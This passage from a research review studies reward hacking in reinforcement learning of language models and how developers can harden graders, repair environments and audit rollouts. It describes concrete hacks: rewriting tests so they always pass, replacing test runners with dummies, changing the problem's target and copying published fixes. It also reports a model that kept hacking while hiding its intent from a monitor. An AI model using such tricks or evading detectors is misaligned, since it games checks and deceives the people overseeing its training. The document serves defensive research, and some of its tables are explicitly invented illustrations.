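The balance shifts as the policy improves. At a pass rate of 90%, an accepted 97 gets only +0.1 and a rejected one gets −0.9. With 48 problems accepting 97 and 16 rejecting it, the net push is 48 × 0.1 − 16 × 0.9 = −9.6. The same hack can therefore become more common early in training and less common later, and only a hack accepted on every problem is never penalized.

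In general, this mechanism depends on where the model's own errors fall. If the model mostly answers 97 on the few problems that accept it, the other problems do little to make that answer less likely. Li and colleagues derive the condition that the mechanism favours a hack when the share of the model's tendency towards it that falls on accepting problems exceeds the pass rate. This share is weighted by how strongly the problems influence one another. The condition predicts only a direction, since other effects of sharing were about as large.

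A control experiment tested whether sharing was the cause by giving each problem its own copy of the same transformer, with the same starting weights. The hack share then barely depended on how many problems accepted the same wrong answer. Even when all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the separate copies reached 95.9% accuracy.

Whether sharing pushes the hack share above its starting value depends on the learning rate. The table shows the average change in percentage points.

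| Learning rate | Each problem has its own wrong answer | All problems share one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −10.3 | −5.1 |
| 0.001 | −10.2 | +2.8 |
| 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| 0.01 | +21.0 | +86.9 |

The main result uses a learning rate of 0.001, a cautious choice because it was the smallest rate that brought the reward close to its maximum. At 0.003 the training reward looked just as good, but training amplified the shared wrong answer in all ten runs that had one. With GRPO in groups of eight, hacking rose above its starting level once about 27% of the problems accepted the same wrong answer.

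The penalty for moving away from the starting model brings training back towards the filter, as the theory predicts, but this isn't always an improvement. When each problem had its own wrong answer, a strong penalty restored the original hack share and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it also stopped training from suppressing the errors.

The model already produced every wrong answer in these runs before training, but the effect of training ranged from nearly eliminating a wrong answer to making it the usual response. Knowing that a model produced a hack before training therefore doesn't help much in predicting how common the hack will become. However, the model is tiny, and errors here count as shared only if they are identical strings, whereas real hacks share a method and differ in wording.

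### Two repairs of equal size

Li and colleagues also trained a model with a grader that made both kinds of error. It accepted one wrong answer on all 64 problems and a different wrong answer on each problem. They then compared a repair that rejected the shared answer with one that rejected the 64 separate answers, so each repair blocked 64 combinations of a problem and a wrong answer.

At a learning rate of 0.001, accuracy was 98.7% after rejecting the shared answer and 90.9% after rejecting the separate ones. At 0.003, the gap was 38 percentage points (95% interval 22 to 55). The training reward stayed above 0.97 under both repairs, so it would not have alerted anyone to the gap.

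Even a control policy with separate parameters for each problem showed a gap of 6 points, because the starting model made one kind of error more often than the other. If the two effects add, sharing parameters across problems accounts for about 32 of the 38 points at the higher learning rate and has an effect indistinguishable from zero at the lower one.

The number of false positives a repair removes is therefore a poor measure of the effort needed to meet the hardening requirement. A developer who first closes the holes that work across many tasks may need far fewer repairs than one who works in any other order. This favours the fixable account if such holes are few and easy to recognise.

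### Hacks learned from a teacher's examples

Hacks can enter large models through distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives one file with the numbers and the target and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. It can therefore pass by solving the problem, changing the target, or rewriting the test so that it always succeeds. A hidden check against the original problem serves as the gold measure.

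OpenAI's o4-mini, the teacher model, produced about 16,000 solutions, and the 15,599 that passed the test were kept, as is common practice. About 1.2% of those had passed by cheating. The teacher had sometimes cheated, without being asked to, when it could not find a solution.

Without distillation, two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct ended up cheating on about 60% of problems, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B also hacked. The other six got better at the actual game. Khalifa and colleagues then distilled those six and trained them again. This time, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached hack rates of 80% to 90% during training, while Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

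Distillation changes more than the hack rate, since it also shows the model thousands of correct solutions. In the cleaner comparison, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was distilled on the data with the cheating examples removed, then put through the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, even though the model could still tamper with the test file, and the model solved about 78% of problems, more than in any other condition. This is good evidence for the fixable account, because a single filtering pass over the data suppressed hacking without any hardening of the environment.

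But it covers only one model and a fairly short run. Training used at most about 160,000 rollouts (4,000 problems, five passes, eight attempts each), about 3% as many as the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run. Clean data also would not have helped with the two models that hacked without any distillation.

The demonstrations influenced which hack appeared. The distilled 7B model rewrote the test in nearly all of its hacks, as its teacher had done. The 3B model, trained only with reinforcement learning, always changed the problem. For example, when asked to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, it failed to find a solution, replaced the target with 175, and answered 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. Removing one kind of demonstration may therefore leave the model able to find other hacks.

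The models also generalized beyond the trick they had seen. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, a language-model monitor classified 3% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions as cheating before this training and 38% afterwards. The flagged solutions mostly copied expected outputs from the visible tests, a behavior that neither the teacher's examples nor the number game had rewarded.

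Li and colleagues hypothesize that this result and Zhang's lie at different points on their scale. Rewriting the test works on every problem, while the errors in Zhang's test suites are specific to one task. Li and colleagues have not measured the relevant quantities in either set of models.

### Runs with nothing planted

Reinforcement learning does not always find the hacks that a grader allows. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The easiest exploit requires only a particular comment in the code. In a harder one, the submitted program changes the inputs that the grader uses to compute the expected outputs. The problem descriptions contain disguised hints, and a secure grader provides the true score.

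EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in many setups, including several attempts per problem and different mixes of exploits. Hacking grew very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told the model to look for hacks. In one typical run, the gap between the vulnerable and secure graders' scores grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Much of that gap came from honest attempts with bugs that weak tests missed.

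Supervised fine-tuning made the difference between model families clearer. EleutherAI fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 other types. The two models were about equally able to hack, as both succeeded on about 35% of the new exploits when the prompt asked for hacks. Without that request, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

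Qwen 3 models can hack, since Qwen3-4B did so in all ten of Wong and colleagues' runs on their standard problems. Their environment has one trick that works on every problem, whereas EleutherAI's splits its rewards among 26 tricks. On Li and colleagues' account, the single trick should spread more easily, although the two environments also differ in other ways.

The results for GPT-OSS 120b depend heavily on the environment. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute fine-tuned it and three other models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing three hacks (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). Without hints in the prompt, the original models never used these hacks, and the fine-tuned ones did so very rarely. The researchers then trained all four on programming-contest problems where the hacks would work. Both Olmo 3 models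 learned to hack in both of their runs, but GPT-OSS 20b and 120b did not, even though the documents had taught them how.

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, implanted no such knowledge, and GPT-OSS 120b still learned to hack reliably. They used a wide variety of coding environments and designed the training to encourage exploration. In one environment, they tried to ensure that no single trick would work on every task, but both GPT-OSS and a second model, Kimi K2.5, found one that did. They replaced the system programs that run the tests with dummies that always report success. Kimi hacked less often at the start, was harder to train, and never discovered the hack in one of the environments.

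Planting knowledge of a hack is thus neither sufficient nor necessary for hacking. But even when nothing is planted, the model's pretraining data may well describe similar tricks. Yudelson and Ivanov's runs therefore show that removing the planted examples would not have been enough to prevent hacking, but they can't show that optimisation invented the hacks.

### How rare a hack can be and still take hold

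Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how a hack's initial frequency affects its chances. Their policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, answers mathematics problems, and a language model judges the answers. Some judges accept empty responses such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 such patterns, they calculated an exposure score before training:

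exposure = rollouts per step × how often the policy produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it.

With 256 rollouts per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of responses and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1 passing responses per step. A pattern that appears in 0.5% and passes 90% of the time has an exposure of about 1.2. The first should spread sooner, although the judge passes the second more often.

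The untrained model produced any of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore added the patterns through a short round of fine-tuning, at doses from 0.3% to 4% of the examples, and rotated the doses so that every pattern received each dose in one of the starting models. A pattern took hold in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. The judge's false-positive rate alone predicted which pattern would be first in only six.

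This is strong evidence for selection, and it extends to displacement. In four further runs, a rule blocked one pattern, as a patch would, and exposure correctly predicted the next hack in three. But the starting model predicts only the first hack. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced it.

Without planted patterns, no hack took hold within 300 steps. One such run produced five of the degenerate responses in 76,800 rollouts. The runs may have been too short for a hack to take hold, so this result doesn't establish that cleaning the starting model prevents hacking. Among the hacks that did spread, the waiting time was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. The unplanted patterns had an exposure about 70 times lower than the lowest that led to hacking within 300 steps. If the same relation held that far outside the tested range, the wait would be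 on the order of 20,000 steps, or 5 million rollouts, which is about the size of the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run. Since hacks took hold only on hard problems, the model could also improve enough at the real task before then to keep the hack from taking hold.

Deng and colleagues found that training settings also affect when hacking starts, so starting frequencies are less useful for comparing different training runs. Lyu and colleagues compared hacks within one run, where they all competed under the same settings.

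### The controls an experiment needs

To find out whether a hack is inherited, an experimenter has to sample the untrained model on the training tasks, with the same prompts and settings, and score the responses with the same grader and gold measure. Showing that a hack is new takes many more samples per problem if it is a mistake specific to one problem than if it is a trick that could work on any problem. Lyu and colleagues drew 16 responses to each of 250 problems, or 4,000 in total, for each level of difficulty. If a general trick never appears in those 4,000 responses, its rate is probably below 0.075%, whereas a problem-specific mistake that never appears in 16 responses could still have a rate as high as 17% on that problem.

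An experiment needs to compare seeded and unseeded starting models, because sampling can't show what would have happened with a different starting model. Both should come from the same original model and be fine-tuned on the same number of examples, with hacks replacing some of the clean examples in the seeded version. Each should then go through identical reinforcement learning several times with the loophole open. Khalifa and colleagues' clean-data run comes close to this design. Golechha and colleagues also trained unseeded models with the loopholes open, and these learned to hack in most settings, but the prompt described the hacks to them. Without unseeded runs that lack such hints, their results don't show how much the documents contributed.

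The comparison has to run long enough to distinguish prevention from delay. Khalifa and colleagues trained models on sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacking examples. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hack rate of about 80% at every percentage, but took longer at lower ones. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at a hack rate of about 19% with 5% hacking examples, and at more than twice that rate with 10% or 20%.

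If unseeded models eventually hack as much as seeded ones, as Llama's results suggest they might, cleaning the data only delays hacking, and larger runs will still reach it. If their hacking levels off at a negligible rate even as RL compute grows, developers can control hacking partly through the starting model, and the graders need less hardening. An unseeded run of 160,000 rollouts would be too short to distinguish these outcomes, according to the rough calculation from Lyu and colleagues' data.

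## Can hardening keep pace with stronger models?

A developer can close a known loophole on either account, but the accounts differ on how fast the hardening requirement (the effort needed to keep the hack rate under a limit) grows with RL compute. One repaired run gives only one value of the requirement, so it can't show how fast the requirement grows. To measure growth, researchers have to put hardened graders under increasing pressure, either by training for longer or by using a more capable model.

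Most researchers have used a more capable model instead of a long training run, because attacking a grader with a finished model takes far less compute. This is an imperfect substitute, because a newer model differs from its predecessor in size and training data as well as in RL compute, and a finished model does not learn from the rewards it receives.

### Do stronger models find more holes?

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examines how successive models passed tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems with automatic tests. Language-model judges read the record of each passing attempt and confirmed a hack only if they found a concrete bypass, evidence of intent and a link to the grade, so ordinary bugs did not count. The table gives the share of passed tasks with at least one confirmed hack.

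| Developer | Older model | Newer model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 73% (Claude Fable 5) | 11% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| OpenAI | 2% (GPT-5.1) | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The newer models exploited tasks that the older ones had passed without hacking. Of the 49 tasks in the first Anthropic comparison, Fable 5 alone hacked 25 and Opus 4.7 alone hacked one. The structural account predicts this when stronger models are tested with the same graders. However, most of the new hacks fitted categories that Luo and colleagues already used, and many involved access to a reference solution. Developers can often reuse a repair for a familiar kind of flaw, which reduces the work of hardening.

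The fall is harder to interpret. Fable 5.1 passed fewer of the exploitable tasks, which explains about 7 points of Anthropic's drop. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the rest to better alignment, because the runs differed in whether models could access the network or the code's history. These differences also make the rise uncertain, so the table does not isolate the effect of capability.

### A weaker model repairs the grader and a stronger one attacks it

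A developer has to harden a grader with today's models, before the next model starts training on it. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a weaker model can do this, using a method that works in rounds.

1. An attacker model tries to earn full reward without doing the task.
2. A fixer model changes the grader so that the attack no longer works.
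3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If the new grader rejects the honest attempt, the change is dropped.
4. The attacker tries again on the repaired grader.

A small model, Gemini 3 Flash, served as both attacker and fixer. On KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics processors, all the tasks share one grader, so a repair found on one task protects the rest. The final grader combined repairs from 13 tasks. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 76% of its attacks on the original grader and none of its attacks on the final one.

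On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with a single reference solution. The fixer's changes then blocked a standard way of submitting honest work, which nobody noticed during the run. After 13 rounds, the grader accepted no attacks but also no honest solutions. A further edit by the small model restored honest success to 98% without letting the attacks back in. But when the researchers loosened the round 5 grader in the same way, 61% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks succeeded. A low attack rate is therefore meaningful only alongside the pass rate for honest work.

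Terminal Bench's command-line tasks are varied, so there was less to share across them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate fell from 39% to 17%, and its honest success rate fell from 76% to 65%.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) improved the method in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They first moved grading into a separate workspace that receives only the files the task asks for. They also let the weaker attacker read the grader, which helps it find flaws it would otherwise miss. To validate each repair, they had a reviewer check that it kept the task's requirements, and they required known honest solutions to pass again and a fresh solver to succeed without help.

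GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, hardened 102 Terminal Bench tasks in up to 15 rounds. Three stronger models then attacked each task three times under each condition. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded for the strongest attacker, Claude Opus 5. An attack counts as a success only if it earned full reward and a judge model confirmed the hack.

| State of the tasks | Honest success | Attack, grader hidden | Attack, grader readable |
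|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate workspace only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| One-off repair, validated | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| One-off repair, not validated | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| Repeated repair, validated | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| Repeated repair, not validated | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

When the attacker can't see the grader, the separate workspace alone accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement. It barely hinders an attacker who can read the grader. Even after full hardening, such an attacker succeeded in at least one of three attempts on 71.6% of the tasks.

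### Whether repeating the repair helps

Zeng and colleagues tested one-off repair by collecting up to 15 successful attacks on each task and then letting the fixer repair the grader once. They compare 63.1% for repeated repair with 72.5% for the version without validation, which also rejected many honest solutions. The two validated versions differ by 20 points, so repeated repair looks better in the fairer comparison.

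The repeated version also cost about six times as much ($1.45 a task against $0.24), so the extra spending could explain part of the gap. Repetition probably explains some of it too, because attack success with a readable grader had already fallen to 76.8% after only two rounds, with at most six attack attempts per task.

Later rounds achieved less. With the grader readable, Opus 5's success rate was 96.1% before the first round, 76.8% after two rounds, 72.9% after five, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after 15. The first two rounds removed 19 points and the last ten removed about 10. Even if the pace of the last five rounds held, reaching 1% would take about 80 more. More rounds might not help, because the loop can stop on a task once the weaker attacker fails three times in a row, even if a stronger attacker could still succeed.

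If a fixed hardening model becomes less effective as attackers improve, the strongest attackers should keep the largest share of their original success. This was the pattern with a readable grader, where Opus 5 kept 64% of its original success rate, GPT-5.6 Sol kept 60%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the weakest of the three at honest work, kept 48%. With a hidden grader, Gemini kept the most, at 35%, while the other two kept 17% to 18%. These results do not establish a trend, because they cover only three models and the order changes with the grader's visibility.

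### What the two accounts make of these attacks

A defender of the fixable account can argue that hardening is cheap enough to repeat with each new generation of models. Hardening by a small model cost $1.45 per task in recorded model fees and eliminated five-sixths of a much stronger model's successful attacks when the stronger model could not read the grader. A policy in training normally cannot read its grader either.

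A defender of the structural account will point to the last column, where attackers could read the grader and most tasks still had an exploitable flaw after 15 rounds of repair with diminishing returns. A long training run returns millions of verdicts, and a policy can gradually learn from them much of what it would learn by reading the grader. On this view, attacks on a readable grader show what optimisation will eventually find.

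Neither reading follows from the data, because the researchers asked the models to attack. Such a test shows whether a capable model can find a hole when it looks for one, but the hack rate in training depends on how often the policy tries and what the reward reinforces. For example, EleutherAI's fine-tuned Qwen model rarely hacked unless the prompt asked it to.

Asking a model to attack a grader can also underestimate the danger. Without seeing the grader, Opus 5 could exploit 295 tasks across Terminal Bench, KernelBench and SETA (a set of automatically generated terminal tasks) before hardening. After hardening, all three of its attempts failed on 201 of those tasks. But if an attack works once in 100 attempts, three attempts will all fail 97% of the time. A training run with 160 attempts per task would have about an 80% chance of at least one success, which it could then reinforce. Zeng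 and colleagues leave reinforcement learning with their hardened graders to future work.

The 102 tasks were also limited to ones that Luna could both solve and hack. The results therefore do not apply to tasks that are too hard for the hardening model, where a developer would most need help.

### Repairing environments while the policy trains

In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026), Lu, Mao and colleagues at Tencent made the repairs during training. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 160 steps of 256 rollouts each, or 40,960 rollouts in total. The 256 training tasks were small software projects from eight families, and each family had its own kind of loophole. A separate auditor supplied the gold measure and did not influence training.

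In the run without repairs, hacking stayed rare for about 50 steps, took hold at step 72 and reached 66% of rollouts in the last ten steps.

1. Automatic detectors examine each passing program for signs of hacking, such as interference with protected files. They look at what the program does, not at how the policy explains it.
2. The suspicious program keeps its reward. Lu and colleagues chose this because a penalty would encourage the policy to disguise its hacks.
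3. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, proposes a repair to the environment.
4. The repair takes effect from the next step if it passes three validation gates. The task description and scored checks must remain intact, the suspicious program must now fail, and known good solutions must still pass.
5. The system copies the repair to similar tasks, where it has to pass the first and third gates again.

The second and third gates protect against false alarms. Suppose a detector wrongly flags a correct program for the largest-number task. The second gate accepts a repair only if it makes this program fail, and the third accepts it only if other correct programs pass. If the grader treats all correct programs alike, no repair can pass both gates, and the environment stays unchanged. The detectors raised 448 false alarms across two runs, and the gates rejected every resulting repair. The assumption that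 the grader treats correct programs alike could still fail elsewhere. For instance, a new time limit might reject a slow but correct program and accept every faster one.

Lu and colleagues measured hacking as the average hack rate over the whole run. They tested the final policy on 120 other tasks whose holes they had left open. Before reinforcement learning, the policy solved 24.2% of these tasks correctly at least once in eight attempts, a measure called pass@8.

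| Treatment | Hack rate in training | Hack rate on held-out tasks | Held-out Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| No repair, zero reward for detected hacks | 0.14% | 0.0% | 38.3% |
| Repair before training, task by task | 37.2% | 84.7% | 20.8% |
| Repair before training, with copying | 0.05% | 0.3% | 41.7% |
| Repair during training, task by task | 0.30% | 0.2% | 44.2% |
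| Repair during training, with copying | 0.06% | 0.0% | 46.7% |

Each treatment was run only once, and the onset of hacking varies between repetitions. Still, the split is so wide and consistent that chance is unlikely to explain the main result. The smaller differences in Pass@8 are much less certain because the confidence intervals of the last three rows overlap heavily.

The number of tasks repaired seems to matter as well as the timing that Lu and colleagues emphasize. Task-by-task repair before training fixed only nine of the 256 tasks, because the untrained policy exposed few of the holes. Copying those repairs to similar tasks covered 192, and hacking then stayed as low as with repair during training. Two families, totaling 64 tasks, kept their holes, yet hacking did not increase sharply there within 160 steps. *Wrong the Same Way* offers a possible explanation, that a hack spreads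 less easily once most tasks reject it. If so, a developer may be able to keep hacking under a limit without closing every hole. A longer run could still amplify hacking in the two unrepaired families.

The run with copying needed 11 direct repairs and 341 copies, which took 0.49 GPU-hours. A complete run took between 108 and 196 GPU-hours, so the repairs used less than half a percent as much computing time as the training. This excludes the researchers' work designing the detectors and the seven types of repair, which they did already knowing the eight families. However, the detectors also caught all 731 exploits of two kinds of hole that appeared only in the final tests.

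### When the hole is a missing test

The eight families mostly contain faults in how an environment protects its tests and data. Lu and colleagues also built 32 tasks that already had this protection and whose only fault was sparse testing, with two or three sample cases per task. The largest-number task, which has no test for negative numbers, has the same kind of fault.

Over 60 steps, the hack rate on these tasks averaged 22.3%. Adding the usual detectors left it at 22.2%, because a program that happens to be right on the samples does nothing forbidden. Lu and colleagues then added a detector that runs several passing programs on new inputs and looks for disagreement. If one program for the largest-number task returns 0 for (−5, −2) and another returns −2, at least one is wrong, and the repair model writes a test to resolve the disagreement. The new detector cut the hack rate to 2.1%.

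The reduction is large, but it leaves the rate above a 1% limit and took far more work than the repairs in the main run. The 32 tasks needed 88 rounds of added tests, or 2.75 per task, while the main run needed 11 direct repairs for 256 tasks. A missing test is specific to its task, so a developer can't copy the repair elsewhere. The work of hardening may therefore grow with the number of tasks when the problem is sparse tests, but hardly at all when tasks share the same fault.

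Detection by disagreement also can't catch a mistake that every passing program makes. For these mistakes, the detector relies on a separate check of the output against the task description.

### How much the seeding matters

Before reinforcement learning, Lu and colleagues trained the policy on 8,000 honest examples and 3,000 examples of hacking. Hacks then appeared within 160 steps, which made the experiment practical, but the repairs mostly dealt with hacks the policy was already close to using at the start. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that hacks could take far longer to appear without such hacking examples, and Lu and colleagues' experiment can't show whether the same detectors would recognise those later hacks.

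In a further run, Lu and colleagues took a policy that had already learned to hack and trained it for 80 more steps on repaired tasks. Hacking on those tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps, but the policy still hacked 85.7% of the time on held-out tasks with open holes. The repairs had removed the reward for hacking on the training tasks, but not the policy's tendency to hack. A developer who starts hardening late may therefore have to harden every environment in which the policy will later work, which is more than an early start would have required.

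### Audits on a small budget

Some developers have a reliable check, such as a very large test suite, that takes too many resources to run on every rollout. They can use it to audit a sample instead of repairing the grader that scores every rollout. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind *Wrong the Same Way*) studies how to use a limited number of these checks. A developer has to choose which accepted rollouts to audit and what reward to give a hack that the audit catches.

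GRPO reinforces a hack most when few other rollouts in its group pass, so Li and colleagues audited whole groups, starting with those that had the fewest passes.

Giving a caught hack the same reward as a failure may not teach the policy to avoid hacking. Suppose a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and a group contains four hacks and 12 failures. If the audit changes the hacks' rewards from 1 to 0, all 16 rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group. If it changes them to −1, the hacks are as far below the failures as they were above them, and the push towards hacking becomes an equal push away from it. In general, if a pass earns a and a failure earns b, the corrected reward for a hack is 2b − a.

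Li and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B in Wong and colleagues' coding environment. They started from a policy that already hacked in 24% of its rollouts, trained it for 40 steps and audited a third of the accepted rollouts.

| Audits | Hack rate in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Random individual rollouts | 46% to 56% |
| Groups in random order | 36% to 52% |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | Near zero in all three runs |

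The three audited versions used the same penalty and budget rule, so the choice of what to audit decided the outcome. The successful version also needed about half as many checks, because its budget was a fraction of the accepted rollouts and fewer rollouts were accepted once hacking stopped.

Auditing 20% of accepted rollouts suppressed hacking in both runs, while auditing 10% left it at 40% and 45%. With larger corrections to the advantages, 10% was enough in a single run, so the audit rate needed is not a fixed property of the task.

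If the fraction of passing rollouts that must be audited stays constant in longer runs, audits cost the same share of every training budget, as the strong fixable account requires. That share could still be large. For example, if half of all rollouts pass, the developer audits 20% of those, and each audit costs ten times as much as a rollout, then auditing costs as much as generating the rollouts.

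The fraction may not stay constant. In one test, Li and colleagues kept the budget at 10% and used a much heavier penalty. The hack rate fell to 2.0% around steps 16 to 20, climbed to 10.2% by steps 36 to 40, and passed 40% soon after they extended the run. The penalty would have looked successful if the experiment had ended at step 20. Li and colleagues have not tested whether hacking also returns after step 40 under their successful settings. They also assume that the expensive check is reliable, and they note that training would push the policy towards any blind spots in the check.

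### Plotting hardening effort against compute

The results so far do not show how the required hardening effort grows with RL compute. Zeng and colleagues varied the hardening effort but did not train models on the hardened tasks. Lu and colleagues trained against repaired environments, but their main comparison used a single run length. Li and colleagues varied the audit budget, but only within 40-step runs. An experiment that measures this growth would need to find the smallest sufficient hardening effort at several levels of RL compute.

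Suppose an experimenter trains copies of one starting model at three run lengths and four levels of spending on hardening, then uses a gold measure to determine the hack rate. The figures in the next two tables are invented.

| Spending on hardening | 100,000 rollouts | 1 million rollouts | 10 million rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 6% | 20% | 45% |
| $500 | 0.9% | 4% | 15% |
| $5,000 | 0.3% | 0.8% | 3% |
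| $50,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

With a limit of 1%, the sufficient amounts of hardening are $500, $5,000 and $50,000. The experimenter plots these amounts against RL compute, using logarithmic scales on both axes. If training costs $10,000 per 100,000 rollouts, hardening adds 5% to the training cost at every run length. The strong fixable account holds over this range, even though hacking rises with compute in every row of the table.

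Other grids would give other curves. The next table starts each curve at the same point.

| Rollouts | Training cost | Flat | Proportional | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $10,000 | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| 1 million | $100,000 | $500 | $5,000 | $15,800 |
| 10 million | $1 million | $500 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| 100 million | $10 million | $500 | $500,000 | $15.8 million |

On logarithmic axes, the flat curve has a slope of 0, which would mean one set of repairs is enough for any run in the range. This might happen if all the reachable holes came from a few shared faults. The proportional curve has a slope of 1, and hardening stays at 5% of the cost of training. Both curves fit the strong fixable account.

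On the accelerating curve, which has a slope of 1.5, the cost of hardening rises from 5% of the cost of training to 16%, 50% and then 158%. This fits the strong structural account.

Sometimes no tested amount of hardening is enough. Zhong and colleagues describe a task that asks the model to securely delete a file. Secure and ordinary deletion produce the same observable result inside the grader's container, so no change to the grader can distinguish them. An experimenter should plot such a case as an arrow pointing upwards from the largest amount tried, because leaving it out would bias the curve towards the fixable account. If a redesigned environment later makes the check possible, the vertical axis should include the effort spent on the redesign, along with the human time spent on detectors and repairs.

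Each point also has to meet a minimum rate of honest success. Without that minimum, the easiest way to satisfy the limit is to use a grader that rejects everything, as the raw KernelBench grader did after 13 rounds.

A flat curve is least reliable when it comes from short runs, because they may all have missed the rare holes. The same $500 of repairs could look sufficient at both 10,000 and 40,000 rollouts, but the curve could still rise at ten million.

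## Why do results from AI laboratories leave the question open?

The experiments so far mostly used small models and runs of at most a few hundred thousand rollouts. AI companies train much larger models on many more environments, harden their graders as they go, and sometimes publish the results. Their training runs come closest to the scale at which the two accounts disagree. But a company that trains a model for release applies all its remedies at once, so the result doesn't show what each remedy did or what would have happened without it.

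### The best case for the fixable account

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for two language models, Pro (1.02 trillion parameters) and Flash (310 billion), on coding, office, design and cybersecurity tasks. Each step used 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts each, or about 25,000 rollouts. Thirty steps make about 750,000 rollouts, a seventh of the number in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run. The rollouts averaged more than 100,000 tokens, and the policy could use tools throughout.

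In early experiments, the model being trained often passed bug-fixing tasks by finding the published fix. When asked to repair an old version of pytest, a program for running tests, it installed a newer version and read the repaired code. Xiaomi responded with several measures.

1. Before reinforcement learning, it trained the models on examples made from these cases, in which the model notices its faulty reasoning and returns to the task.
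2. It removed build logs, cached files and later versions of the code from the environments, and restricted network access.
3. A "hack agent", a model told to look for exploits, attacked the cleaned environments. Engineers closed the holes it found and ran it again, until it found none in any environment.
4. Regular audits of the rollouts looked for new hacks during training, and engineers used the findings to improve the environments.
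5. On most coding tasks, a grading model compared the rollouts in each group. If it confirmed that a solution depended on a leaked or outside answer, it set the reward to zero before the algorithm computed the advantages.

Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout both final runs. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, Pro's score rose from 58.4 to 72.6 and Flash's from 48.7 to 65.7. The strong fixable account predicts this combination of low hacking and rising performance at this scale.

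Hardening also looks affordable. Pro's reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million, and grading accounted for 12.7% of that, or about $330,000. This is only a rough estimate of the cost of hardening, because it includes ranking honest solutions by quality and leaves out the cleanup before training.

### What the 2% figure measures

Xiaomi used hack detection in training as well as in measurement, giving confirmed hacks zero reward. This could have kept hacking low even if the cleanup had achieved little. In Lu and colleagues' much smaller experiment, giving detected hacks zero reward nearly eliminated hacking without any repairs. Xiaomi did not train a copy of either model on the original environments, so nobody knows how much hacking the cleanup prevented.

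Xiaomi's closest comparison is a pair of smaller, code-only Flash runs, one with the online grading model and one without. In audits, policies trained without it increasingly used workarounds to pass tests, such as suppressing error messages, relaxing validation and changing settings just for the evaluation. Policies trained with it tended to write smaller, more precise patches. Xiaomi gives no hack rates for the two runs. The grading model also both penalised hacks and rewarded quality, so the comparison doesn't isolate either effect.

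The 2% also counts the hacks that the grading model caught, whereas the hack rate counts only those that earned reward. Suppose the grading model confirms hacks in 1.6% of rollouts. If it catches 80% of all hacks, the policy hacks in 2% of rollouts and earns reward for hacking in 0.4%. If it catches only 20%, the policy hacks in 8% and earns reward for it in 6.4%. The published curve would look the same in both cases, but an independent gold measure on a random sample of rollouts would distinguish them.

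Some false positives fall outside the definition. A loop that starts from 0 in the largest-number task doesn't depend on a leaked answer, so the grading model would have no grounds to confirm it as a hack. Before training, Xiaomi looked for such errors by having a coding agent attempt each task four times and an auditing model flag passing solutions that it judged wrong. The 2% figure doesn't include any such errors that remained.

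Training against a detector can also teach a model to avoid detection. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a coding model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to hack. Under strong optimisation, the model kept hacking but stopped revealing its intentions. The problem may be milder for Xiaomi, whose grading model looked for evidence that a solution came from elsewhere, because the record of a download is harder to hide than an intention. Still, a flat curve of confirmed hacks can't rule out growth in hacks that leave less evidence.

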